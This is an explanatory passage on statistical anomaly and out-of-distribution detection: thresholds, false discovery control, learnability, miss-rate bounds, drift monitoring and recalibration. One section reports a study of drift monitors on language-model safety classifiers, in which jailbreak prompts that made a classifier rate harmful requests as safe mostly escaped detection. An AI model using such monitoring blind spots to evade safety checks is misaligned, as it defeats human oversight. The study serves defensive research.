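1. Near x, normal and anomalous inputs occur in the proportion (1 − p)f₀(x) to p·f₁(x).
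2. The expected cost of flagging x is therefore proportional to (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − p)f₀(x), and the expected cost of accepting it to (cost of a miss) × p·f₁(x).
3. Flagging is cheaper when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose that normal sensor readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and faulty ones a Gaussian with mean 3, both with variance 1, and that one reading in 1,000 is faulty. The density ratio is e^(3x − 4.5), which rises with x, so the rule is equivalent to a threshold on the reading itself. The table gives the expected errors for 100,000 readings, of which 100 are faulty.

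| How the engineer sets the threshold | Flag readings above | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 1.64 | 4,995 | 9 |
| Cost rule, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 2.27 | 1,170 | 23 |
| Cost rule, equal costs | 3.80 | 7 | 79 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the first threshold does as much harm as 5,870 false alarms and the second as much as 3,490. The 5% threshold would be the least harmful only if a miss were about 650 times as bad as a false alarm, so an engineer who picks 5% out of habit is unknowingly assuming that ratio.

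Most detectors have no estimate of f₁ and flag x when f₀(x) is low. This is the cost rule with f₁ set to a constant c, because the condition then becomes

f₀(x) < c × (cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm) × p / (1 − p).

Scoring by normal density alone therefore assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the input space. This spread must have a finite range, and the choice of range affects the threshold. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an engineer who expects faulty readings anywhere between −5 and 5 should flag readings beyond ±2.71. For a range of −50 to 50, the limits are ±3.46.

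Either way, the detector treats −3 and 3 alike. If all faults come from the Gaussian around 3, the normal density at −3 is about 730,000 times the faulty density, so flagging that reading is a waste. The even spread makes more sense as protection against unforeseen faults.

### False discovery rate control

A developer who knows neither p nor f₁ can still limit the share of flags that are false by judging a batch of inputs together. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this share, which counts as zero when the detector flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level α, using a p-value for each input. With conformal p-values, it works as follows:

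1. Compute the p-values of all m inputs in the batch and sort them in increasing order.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

A normal input has a p-value of at most t with probability no higher than t, so a cutoff of t produces at most mt false flags on average. With t = αk/m, that is αk false flags, or a share α of the k inputs flagged. (This is only the intuition, since k itself depends on the data. The full proof takes that into account.)

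Whether the procedure flags an input depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose that a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.012, 0.018 and 0.025, with the rest above 0.2. At a level of 10%, the limits for the three smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The smallest is above its limit, but the third is below its limit, so the procedure flags all three inputs. If the other two had looked normal, it would not have flagged the input with a p-value of 0.012.

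Conformal p-values in one batch are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration sample. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within its limit if the normal inputs are independent.

The limit applies to the share of flags that are false, averaged over batches. In a batch with no anomalies, every flag is false, so at a 10% level up to one such batch in ten may contain flags. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) also point out in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that a user who sees few flags at 5% and then switches to 10% loses the guarantee.

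Their alternative bounds the share of false flags in the actual batch for all thresholds at once, so the user can look at the results before choosing a threshold. If no scores are equal, the joint distribution of normal inputs' p-values depends only on the sizes of the two samples, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. The simulation gives a curve that stays above the share of low p-values among normal inputs in, say, 90% of cases. Comparing this curve with the number of flags at each threshold gives the bound.

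### When the calibration sample is too small

In a batch of 1,000 inputs at a 10% level, a lone discovery needs a p-value of at most 0.0001. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) works through an example with 1,000 calibration inputs. The smallest possible p-value is then just under 0.001, so at least ten inputs must have very low p-values before the procedure can flag any. If a batch contains five anomalies, and all five score higher than every calibration input, the procedure still finds them only 3.1% of the time, when enough normal inputs happen to have low p-values too. No better score can raise this rate. With ten such anomalies, the procedure always finds all of them.

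The anomalies can trigger flags by themselves only if n + 1 is at least 1/(αp), where p is their share of the batch. The batch size cancels out because a larger batch has stricter limits but also contains more anomalies. With one anomaly in 1,000 and a 10% level, the minimum is again 9,999 calibration inputs.

Stronger guarantees require more calibration data. With the 90% margin of Bates and colleagues, the smallest possible p-value from 1,000 calibration inputs is 0.0046, so at least 46 inputs in the batch of 1,000 must have that p-value, instead of ten, for any to count as a discovery. Detecting a single anomaly on its own would take about 46,000 calibration inputs.

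Having the minimum number of calibration inputs does not guarantee detection, because most anomalies do not score higher than every possible normal input. Suppose one normal input in 10,000 scores higher than a particular anomaly. With 9,999 calibration inputs, there is a 37% chance that none scores higher than the anomaly. If any does, the anomaly's p-value is too high for it to be the only discovery.

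### How good the score must be

Hennhöfer and Preisach also derive how well the score must separate anomalies from normal inputs. Let G be the share of anomalies beyond a threshold that normal inputs exceed with probability t. With large samples, the procedure can use that threshold only if

G / t ≥ 1 + (1/α − 1) / p.

At a 10% level, the right-hand side is 91 if one input in ten is anomalous, 901 if one in 100 is, and 9,001 if one in 1,000 is. The false alarm rate of the detector in the base-rate example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% for it to catch 95% of anomalies with no more than 10% of its flags being false.

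AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false alarm rates. Suppose one detector scores half of the anomalies above every normal input and gives the other half the same distribution of scores as normal inputs. A second detector spreads all the anomalies evenly over the top half of the normal scores. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the first catches 50% of anomalies and the second 0.02%.

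In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that detectors with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they detected. Different calibration samples of the same size could change that share by just as much. When they tested isolation forest and two other detectors on eight real datasets from ADBench, detection was sometimes poor even with a large enough calibration sample, which suggests that the scores were the cause. A developer whose detector flags nothing should check the sample-size condition first, because the check needs no labels and, if the condition fails, a better score won't solve the problem.

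### Why normal data cannot limit misses

None of these procedures limits the miss rate. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) states that no procedure can do so without prior information about the distributions that anomalies may come from.

In one example, two scores are independent standard Gaussians for normal inputs, and a detector flags inputs whose scores have a high sum. If foreign inputs raise the first score by 1 and lower the second by 1, the sum has the same distribution as for normal inputs, so at a false alarm rate of 5% the detector catches only 5% of the foreign inputs. Testing the scores separately, with the same overall false alarm rate, catches about 17%. But if foreign inputs raise both scores by 1, the sum catches 41% and the separate tests catch 32%. A developer who has only normal data cannot tell which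 method will catch more foreign inputs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any method trained only on normal data can succeed. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible within its family of detectors as the normal sample grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and foreign distributions under consideration, whatever the share of foreign inputs.

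If any pair of normal and foreign distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any family with more than one way of dividing inputs into normal and foreign. The main obstacle is overlap between the two distributions. Suppose that normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and foreign ones between 0.5 and 1. In the upper half, the foreign density is twice the normal density. If missed detections and false alarms count equally, the best rule flags the upper half when more than a third of all readings are foreign, and flags nothing when fewer are. The normal sample looks the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from it which rule to use.

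Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the family has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family's members can label in every possible way. It is normally finite for neural networks of a fixed size, and in ordinary classification a finite VC dimension is what makes learning possible.

For fully connected networks with softmax or energy scores, detection is learnable when normal and foreign inputs do not overlap, given a suitable network, exactly when there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, but that is of little practical help because a small colour image can take about 10^7,398 different forms. With a single normal class, the network must be able to represent practically every way of dividing those forms into normal and foreign.

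### Conditions that make detection learnable

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many normal distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be close to optimal both on the normal data and against every foreign distribution that may accompany them. Far OOD detection is learnable if the input space is bounded and there is a minimum gap between normal and foreign inputs. A nearest-neighbour detector then works, given enough data. Fang and colleagues leave open when it is feasible to detect near OOD inputs, which may overlap with normal ones.

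*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) refines these results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues use uniform learnability, which requires a single sample size that suffices for every permitted distribution. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still reaches any desired accuracy, but the amount of data it needs is not known in advance. The table covers only cases where normal and foreign inputs do not overlap.

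| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between normal and foreign inputs | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| A smooth density, with known limits on how fast it changes, for either the normal or the foreign inputs | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| A convex normal region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
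| A convex normal region and a normal distribution with a density | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, who expected a finite VC dimension to be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This family of rules has a VC dimension of only 1, since no rule in it can flag two numbers. But if all foreign inputs fall on the excluded number, it can't be identified from any finite sample of normal numbers.

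The smooth-density result is the most encouraging for near OOD because it does not require a fixed gap between normal and foreign inputs. If the foreign density is smooth and zero at every normal input, it must be low nearby, so a detector that accepts small neighbourhoods of the training points will miss few foreign inputs.

If the gap τ between normal and foreign inputs is known, a detector can accept any input within a distance τ of a training input and flag the rest. It never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms decrease as the sample grows. But it can need an enormous amount of data. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion balls of radius 0.1. The gap also has to exist in the features that the detector uses, and a classifier's features may not preserve it.

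Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have some of these favourable properties. This explanation is plausible for far-OOD data, but they do not test whether any benchmark meets their conditions.

### Bounding the miss rate with unlabelled data

A developer can limit misses by using a second sample that contains some anomalies, even if nobody has labelled them. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents such a method, developed with surveys of freshwater insects in mind. Dietterich, who worked on both projects, describes a classifier for 54 kinds of insect that indicate the health of a stream. The United States has about 1,200 species, and samples also contain leaves and small stones. The researchers have clean photographs of the 54 kinds, plenty of unsorted field samples, and perhaps a reasonable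 idea of the share of a sample that falls outside those kinds.

Let F₀(t), F_a(t) and F_m(t) be the shares of normal inputs, anomalies and mixed inputs that score no higher than t. F_a(t) is the miss rate at threshold t. If a share p of the mixed sample is anomalous, then

F_m(t) = (1 − p)F₀(t) + p·F_a(t), and so F_a(t) = [F_m(t) − (1 − p)F₀(t)] / p.

The method estimates F₀ from the clean sample and F_m from the mixed one, then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most a target q. For example, suppose p is 10%, and 95% of the clean inputs and 87% of the mixed ones score below a threshold. The estimated miss rate is then (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1, or 15%.

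Dividing by p magnifies sampling errors. If the share in the mixed sample had been 88% instead of 87%, the estimate would have been 25%. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − p)/p)²

inputs. The table gives this number for q = 5%, ε = 5% and δ = 5%, which together guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% certainty.

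| Share of anomalies in the mixed sample | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion |

The formula is conservative, and Liu and colleagues found that smaller samples often work in practice. In their experiments with artificial data, the detector generally met its target of catching 95% of anomalies when samples were large and anomalies were common, but often fell short otherwise.

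The threshold remains valid if the share of anomalies later changes, as long as the kinds of anomaly stay the same. A developer can therefore collect the mixed sample where anomalies are common. Raising their share from 1% to 10% reduces the data needed by a factor of about 110.

The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score leads to many false alarms. With random scores, the detector would have to flag 95% of normal inputs to catch 95% of anomalies. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues used isolation forest on six tabular datasets in the extended version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022). With a target of 95% detection, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the share of anomalies.

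### How well the anomaly share must be known

The developer needs only an upper bound on the share of anomalies, provided that anomalies do not tend to score lower than normal inputs. But a loose bound can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated the share by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the detection rate rose by at most 4.7 points, while the false alarm rate rose by up to 24.6 points.

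Underestimating the share removes the guarantee. In the example with a true miss rate of 15%, a developer who estimated the share at 9% instead of 10% would calculate a miss rate of 6%.

The two samples alone are not enough to set the upper bound on the share of anomalies. Suppose that 10% of the mixed inputs are anomalous, but half of these have the same scores as normal inputs. The data then look the same as if 5% were anomalous and all were easy to detect. A developer who assumed 5% could believe that the detector missed one anomaly in 20 when it missed half. In general, the data are consistent with any share above the true one, so they can provide only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating the share and found that several gave usable results, but the guarantee requires an upper bound.

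The developer therefore has to estimate the upper bound on the share of anomalies from experience or by having experts label a random part of the mixed sample. If experts label 1,000 random inputs and find ten anomalies, the developer can be 95% sure that the share is below about 1.7%.

When experts can recognise anomalies reliably, labelling may also be the better way to check the miss rate. If a detector with a fixed threshold catches all of 29 randomly chosen anomalies, the developer can be 95% sure that it misses no more than 10% of anomalies. If 1% of inputs are anomalies, finding 29 means labelling about 2,900 inputs, whereas the guarantee without labels requires 34.6 million inputs in each sample. The unlabelled method is more useful when anomalies are common or labelling is very slow.

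Both approaches assume that future anomalies will come from the same distribution as those in the sample. This assumption is reasonable for a survey that returns to similar streams, but Liu and colleagues say their guarantee is meaningless against an adversary, who can choose inputs that the detector misses.

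## Keeping the threshold valid after deployment

A threshold has its guaranteed false alarm rate only while new normal inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. After deployment, sensors age, seasons change and users find new ways to phrase the same request. The inputs may all still be normal, but their scores no longer follow the distribution used to set the threshold.

A small shift in scores can greatly increase the false alarm rate. If normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an ageing sensor adds 0.5 to each, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produces 12.6%, one set for 1% produces 3.4%, and one set for 0.1% produces 0.48%. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. Downward drift reduces false alarms, but if it also lowers the scores of anomalies, the detector misses more of them.

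Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal inputs in 96 combinations of networks and datasets, covering images, text and scanned documents. Thresholds set on training data flagged an average of 19.4% of new normal inputs, while thresholds set on held-out test data flagged 10.0%. The features varied more widely in the new data, so correcting only their mean did not reduce the gap. Correcting the mean and variance closed about 75% of it when the new normal data were known, but only 38% when the correction had to be estimated from the incoming stream. These are one author's results, from a preprint of July 2026.

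This gap is between training data and test data, not between earlier and later inputs. Some of it may therefore come from setting the threshold on data the model was already fitted to, rather than from drift over time.

### The CUSUM rule

A developer can monitor the scores for signs that their distribution has changed. The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up evidence from successive inputs. Let f be the density of scores before the change and g the density after it. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the rule as

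S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(g(x_t) / f(x_t))), with S₀ = 0,

where x_t is the score at time t. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a level b. Before a change, the logarithm is negative on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards it is positive on average, and the sum climbs.

If f and g are Gaussians with means 0 and 1, respectively, and variance 1, the logarithm equals x_t − 0.5. In this short run, the drift begins at the fifth reading.

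| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| x_t − 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Sum S_t | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With b = 4, the alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth since the drift began. None of the ten scores is above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, so a detector that tested each reading separately would have flagged nothing.

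A monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer chooses the average time before one occurs. The table gives approximate figures for this example.

| Alarm level b | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings needed to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

The delay grows roughly in proportion to b, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially. Raising b can therefore make false alarms much rarer while delaying detection by only a few readings, provided that the drift is as large as expected. If the mean rises by only 0.5 instead of 1, detection at b = 4 takes about 27 readings instead of 8.

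In practice, nobody knows g in advance. Guo and Su monitor the errors of a model that predicts how nearby road users will move. They replace g with f shifted upwards by the smallest change worth detecting. In their tests, the average delay was 8.2 steps with g known, 9.1 with only its mean and variance known, and 12.4 with the shifted f. The false alarm rate was about 3.5% in all three cases.

Normal data can also have several modes. Prediction errors are larger in a busy city centre than on a motorway, so Guo and Su estimate which mode the car is in and give each mode its own density and alarm level. In simulations, this reduced the average detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2 when conditions switched but tended to persist, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 when they never switched.

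An alarm level tuned at one site may not work at another. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used CUSUM on synthetic patient data to monitor differences in a model's error rates between groups of patients. False alarms and missed shifts depended far more on the simulated cohort than on the disease, so an alarm level tuned on one cohort did not work reliably on another.

### Comparing windows of inputs

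Another approach compares a window of recent inputs with a fixed reference sample. One measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of scores. A window can reveal a shift that is too small to see in any single input.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detectors that score single images and detectors that test windows of images, both on aerial photographs. Their classifier's accuracy dropped from 98% to 84% on photographs from a different collection. Single-image scores separated the two collections only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, but a drone has to collect a full window before it can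 run the test.

CUSUM and window tests only signal that the detector's model, score or threshold may need revision. They do not identify the cause, since a run of anomalies can raise the scores just as drift does.

### Shift detection for safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) applied a KS monitor to four classifiers that judge whether prompts to a language model are harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, a mixture of languages or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift.

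With five kinds of shift and 20 random seeds, this made 800 cases. The monitor detected the shift in 694 of them (86.8%), and with windows of 100, detection took an average of 40 prompts. The 106 failures were all false alarms, raised either before the shift or also on a matching stream that had no shift.

Depending on the classifier, 2% to 10% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift triggered a false alarm. At 5% per stream, a monitor would have an even chance of raising a false alarm within about 7,000 prompts if successive 500-prompt stretches were independent.

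The benchmark's shift is also easier to detect than most real drift. The prompts before the shift were harmless and those after it mostly harmful, so any working classifier would score them differently. The results show that the monitor detects a large change in the mix of traffic, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy. When Leong restricted the attacks to 22 that had made one classifier rate harmful prompts as safe, the monitor on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacked prompts scored much like harmless ones.

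Shifts that affect only part of the traffic take longer to detect. In a simulation with one classifier, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM reached the same detection rate with 4% of prompts from the new source, but it took about 930 prompts to detect the change, compared with 88 when the share was 12%.

More varied harmless traffic also increased false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform stream of harmless prompts with a mixture that included conversations, code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on a sample of the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run gave false alarms on almost every stream and another showed hardly any change. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

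Some monitors can, in principle, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A betting test starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the scores have moved away from their normal mean. If nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The guarantee requires the exact normal mean, which Leong had to estimate. The test detected the shift in all 120 streams but took 36 prompts on average, compared with 28 for a KS monitor with the same reference data.

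### Reweighting the old calibration data

After an alarm, the developer can reset the threshold without changing the model or the score. One way is to reweight the old calibration inputs so that they resemble the new ones. In the earlier example, 5% of the calibration images showed night but the car was driven at night half the time, so each night image should count 19 times as much as a daytime one. In general, each calibration input gets a weight equal to the density of the new data at that point divided by the density of the old data there.

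Leong tried this on prediction sets, which list every label the classifier considers plausible and should contain the right one 90% of the time. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using the safety classifier's internal features. For three of the four safety classifiers, the method failed silently. With hundreds or thousands of features and only a few hundred examples, the simple classifier separated old from new perfectly. Every old example then received the same minimum weight, and since equal weights change nothing, the correction had almost no effect.

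Reducing the features to 32 with PCA largely solved this problem on the jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one safety classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another. The failure returned with 128 features. But the gains are hard to interpret because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful. Reweighting is meant for covariate shift and has no guarantee when the labels change too.

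### Recalibrating from recent inputs

A simpler method is to set the threshold using recent inputs, but these usually include unlabelled anomalies. If they included none, the developer could set the threshold at the 90% quantile of the last few thousand scores and get a false alarm rate of about 10%.

Balachandran handles this by limiting the share of all recent inputs that the detector flags. Let π be the share of anomalies in the stream and α the limit on false alarms.

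1. Normal inputs make up a share 1 − π of the stream.
2. In the worst case, every flagged input is normal. The false alarm rate is then the flagged share of the stream divided by 1 − π.
3. Flagging at most α(1 − π) of the stream therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below α.

If the limit on false alarms is 10% of normal inputs and 5% of all inputs are anomalies, the detector may flag up to 9.5% of recent inputs, less a margin for sampling error. If it catches every anomaly, false alarms can make up at most 4.5% of all inputs, which is 4.7% of normal inputs. The rule is therefore stricter than necessary when anomalies are easy to detect.

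The developer also needs an upper bound on π. They can set it by policy, for instance by planning for at most 5% anomalies, and the guarantee then needs no assumption about what the anomalies look like. Alternatively, they can estimate π from conformal p-values computed with the old calibration data. About half of the normal inputs should have p-values above 0.5, so if only 46% of the stream does, the estimate is 1 − 0.46/0.5, or 8% anomalies. Drift that raises normal scores also lowers their p-values, which makes the estimate too high and the threshold even stricter. The estimate can be too low if many anomalies have ordinary scores, as can any estimate of π from unlabelled data.

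Balachandran tested the second version in 1,695 cases where the old threshold's false alarm rate exceeded its target by at least a fifth and anomalies made up no more than 10% of the stream. The new false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. However, the detector caught a median of only 67% as many anomalies as it would have with a threshold set on new data known to be normal.

### Updating the model or its stored examples

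Resetting the threshold does not help if drift has changed the scores so that they no longer separate normal from foreign inputs. Some detectors therefore keep learning after deployment, which updates the model from the first step and so changes the scores in the second. Without labels, these detectors have to learn from their own decisions.

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep two averages of a classifier's features, one for inputs believed to be normal and one for inputs believed to be foreign.

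1. On the first batch of inputs, the detector uses softmax confidence to divide the batch into two groups and averages the features of each.
2. On each later batch, it computes s(x) = d_N / (d_N + d_F), where d_N and d_F are the distances from x to the normal and foreign averages.
3. It splits the batch into two groups by this score, discards inputs unusually far from their group's average, and moves the stored averages towards those of the new groups.

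Lee and colleagues tested the method with 15 kinds of heavy image damage, such as noise and blur, applied to both normal and foreign images. With ImageNet as the normal data, its AUROC was at least 9 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods on damaged images, and about 5 points higher on undamaged ones. The two averages can swap places, and later updates then keep them swapped. The detector therefore regularly compares them with a fresh grouping based on softmax confidence and swaps them back if necessary.

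In the main tests, half of the inputs in every batch were foreign, which suits a method that divides each batch in two. If a batch had no foreign inputs, the method would still label some normal inputs as foreign.

Other methods face similar risks. *TTL* (2026) works with image-text models, for which developers otherwise have to guess captions for foreign images. It learns the captions from images that a basic detector has labelled as foreign, after filtering out doubtful ones. *TINS* (2026), which also learns descriptions of foreign images during use, warns that normal images can enter the collection and that a larger collection can cause more errors because it lowers the scores by which the method recognises normal images. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts an ordinary classifier using one stored input per class. It checks at intervals whether the classifier has begun to assign the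 stored inputs to only a few classes and, if so, restores the original parameters and examples.

### How a detector poisons its own memory

Balachandran studied what happens when such errors accumulate. The main test used a detector that adds the most foreign-looking part of each batch to a memory and gives higher scores to new inputs that resemble what is stored there. If a batch contains no anomalies, the detector adds only normal inputs. These raise the scores of similar normal inputs, which are then more likely to be added too.

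Let ρ be the share of wrong examples in the memory. Balachandran found that the share of wrong examples among new additions is close to a + bρ, with a ≈ 0.05 and b ≈ 0.945. ρ stops changing when the two shares are equal, so ρ = a + bρ, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b) = 0.05/0.055, or about 91%. Without the feedback, b would be 0 and the share would settle at 5%.

The measured share was over 90% in streams where anomalies were rare and came in bursts. When anomalies made up no more than 10% of such streams, updating the detector lowered its AUROC by 0.163 on average. In a repeat with new random seeds, the loss was 0.114. A second type of detector, which adds normal-looking inputs to a memory of normal examples, lost only about 0.03.

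Part of the damage follows from arithmetic. If a detector adds 10% of every batch to its memory and only 1% of inputs are anomalous, at least 90% of the additions must be normal, however good the scores are. Balachandran likewise attributes the slope of nearly 1 to adding a fixed fraction, not to the networks. In a separate test, the average AUROC loss was 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it added half.

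The proposed remedy breaks the loop with a gate that does not use the memory to decide what to add. Instead, it compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of normal data, using the original score. At the settings tested, a candidate needs a conformal p-value below about 0.006 to be added. The expected number of wrong additions in a batch of 64 inputs is then at most about 0.6, whatever the memory already contains. This limit holds even if an attacker chooses the anomalies, because wrong additions are by definition normal inputs, which the attacker does not control.

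In the main tests, at most 11% of the gated memory was wrong. The gate must be able to add nothing, which a fixed-fraction rule can't do. The gate also relies on the reserve matching current normal data. Balachandran drew the reserve from the same test data as the stream, so these tests did not show how well the gate works under drift.

The safe memory did not improve detection. The gated detector ranks inputs by the original score, so its AUROC stays the same. Using the memory for a second test, with the false alarm budget split between the two, caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer anomalies than using the whole budget on the original score. In these settings, a developer would have done better not to update the detector. Lee and colleagues reported gains, even on undamaged images, but half of the inputs in their main tests were foreign, so the gains may not carry over to streams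 where anomalies are rare.

### When drift and anomalies look the same

Recalibrating from unlabelled inputs lost about a third of the detections, and Balachandran proves that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case. In the proof, two different situations produce exactly the same stream of scores. If the limit on false alarms is 10%, the "tail" is the highest-scoring 10% of the original normal data.

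- **Harmless drift:** There are no anomalies, but normal data have changed. Of every 1,000 inputs, 950 follow the old distribution, which puts 95 of them in the tail. The other 50 all fall in the tail, spread in the same way.
- **Anomalies:** Normal data have not changed, but 50 of every 1,000 inputs are anomalies whose scores are distributed exactly like the tail. The 950 normal inputs put another 95 there.

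In both cases, 145 of every 1,000 inputs lie in the tail, with the same distribution of scores. A procedure without labels must therefore choose its threshold in the same way for both.

If the cause is drift, all 145 inputs are normal, and the limit allows the detector to flag at most 100 of them, or 69% of the tail. If the cause is anomalies, the threshold that flags 69% of the tail also catches 69% of the anomalies, because they are spread like the rest of the tail. With labels, the developer could have kept the old threshold and caught all 50 anomalies while still meeting the 10% limit.

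For a limit α and a share π of anomalies, the cap is

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

With α at 10%, this gives 92% for 1% anomalies, 69% for 5% and 53% for 10%.

The cap applies only to anomalies that look exactly like high-scoring normal inputs. A detector can catch all the anomalies if they score far above anything normal. The median of 67% in Balachandran's tests is close to the cap, but this doesn't mean the method is nearly optimal, as Balachandran points out. Most of the test anomalies were easier to distinguish from normal inputs, and some of the loss came from the margin for sampling error.

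A few labels can distinguish the two cases. If an expert checks ten random inputs from the tail, none will be anomalous in the first case. In the second, about a third of the tail is anomalous, so the chance of finding no anomaly among the ten is 1.5%.

### Adjusting the threshold from human labels

In many applications, an expert examines the flagged inputs anyway, and the resulting labels can be used to adjust the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) use these labels in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* to limit the miss rate, which they call the false positive rate. Their method changes only the threshold and works with any score.

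1. At first, the system sends every input to the expert.
2. Once it has a threshold, the expert labels all flagged inputs and a random share p of the accepted ones. In the experiments, p was 20%.
3. The system estimates the miss rate from the foreign inputs found so far. A foreign input found in a random check counts 1/p times, to represent those that nobody checked.
4. It then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin is at most α.

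Suppose the expert finds 190 foreign inputs among the flags and two in the random checks. With p at 20%, those two count as ten, so the estimated miss rate is 10/200, or 5%. Without the random checks, the system would have no evidence of its misses. The margin shrinks as labels accumulate. It holds at all times and for all thresholds simultaneously, so the system can keep adjusting the threshold without losing the guarantee.

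When foreign inputs are rare, the system can take a long time to start accepting inputs on its own. In simulations with a 5% limit on misses, the expert first had to label about 1,800 inputs when 20% were foreign, and about 14,000 when 2.5% were.

Drift in the normal data does not affect the miss rate, so the guarantee still holds, but the drift can greatly increase the number of normal inputs sent to the expert. A developer who wants to control the false alarm rate instead could label the highest-scoring inputs in a recent window, as Bashari and colleagues do with calibration data.

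The guarantee fails if the foreign inputs change. To adapt, Vishwakarma and colleagues use only a window of the most recent labelled foreign inputs. If the estimated miss rate exceeds the limit by more than the margin, the system can discard these labelled inputs and start again by sending everything to the expert. With a small window, the system detects the change sooner, but the margin stays wide, so it keeps flagging more normal inputs than necessary.

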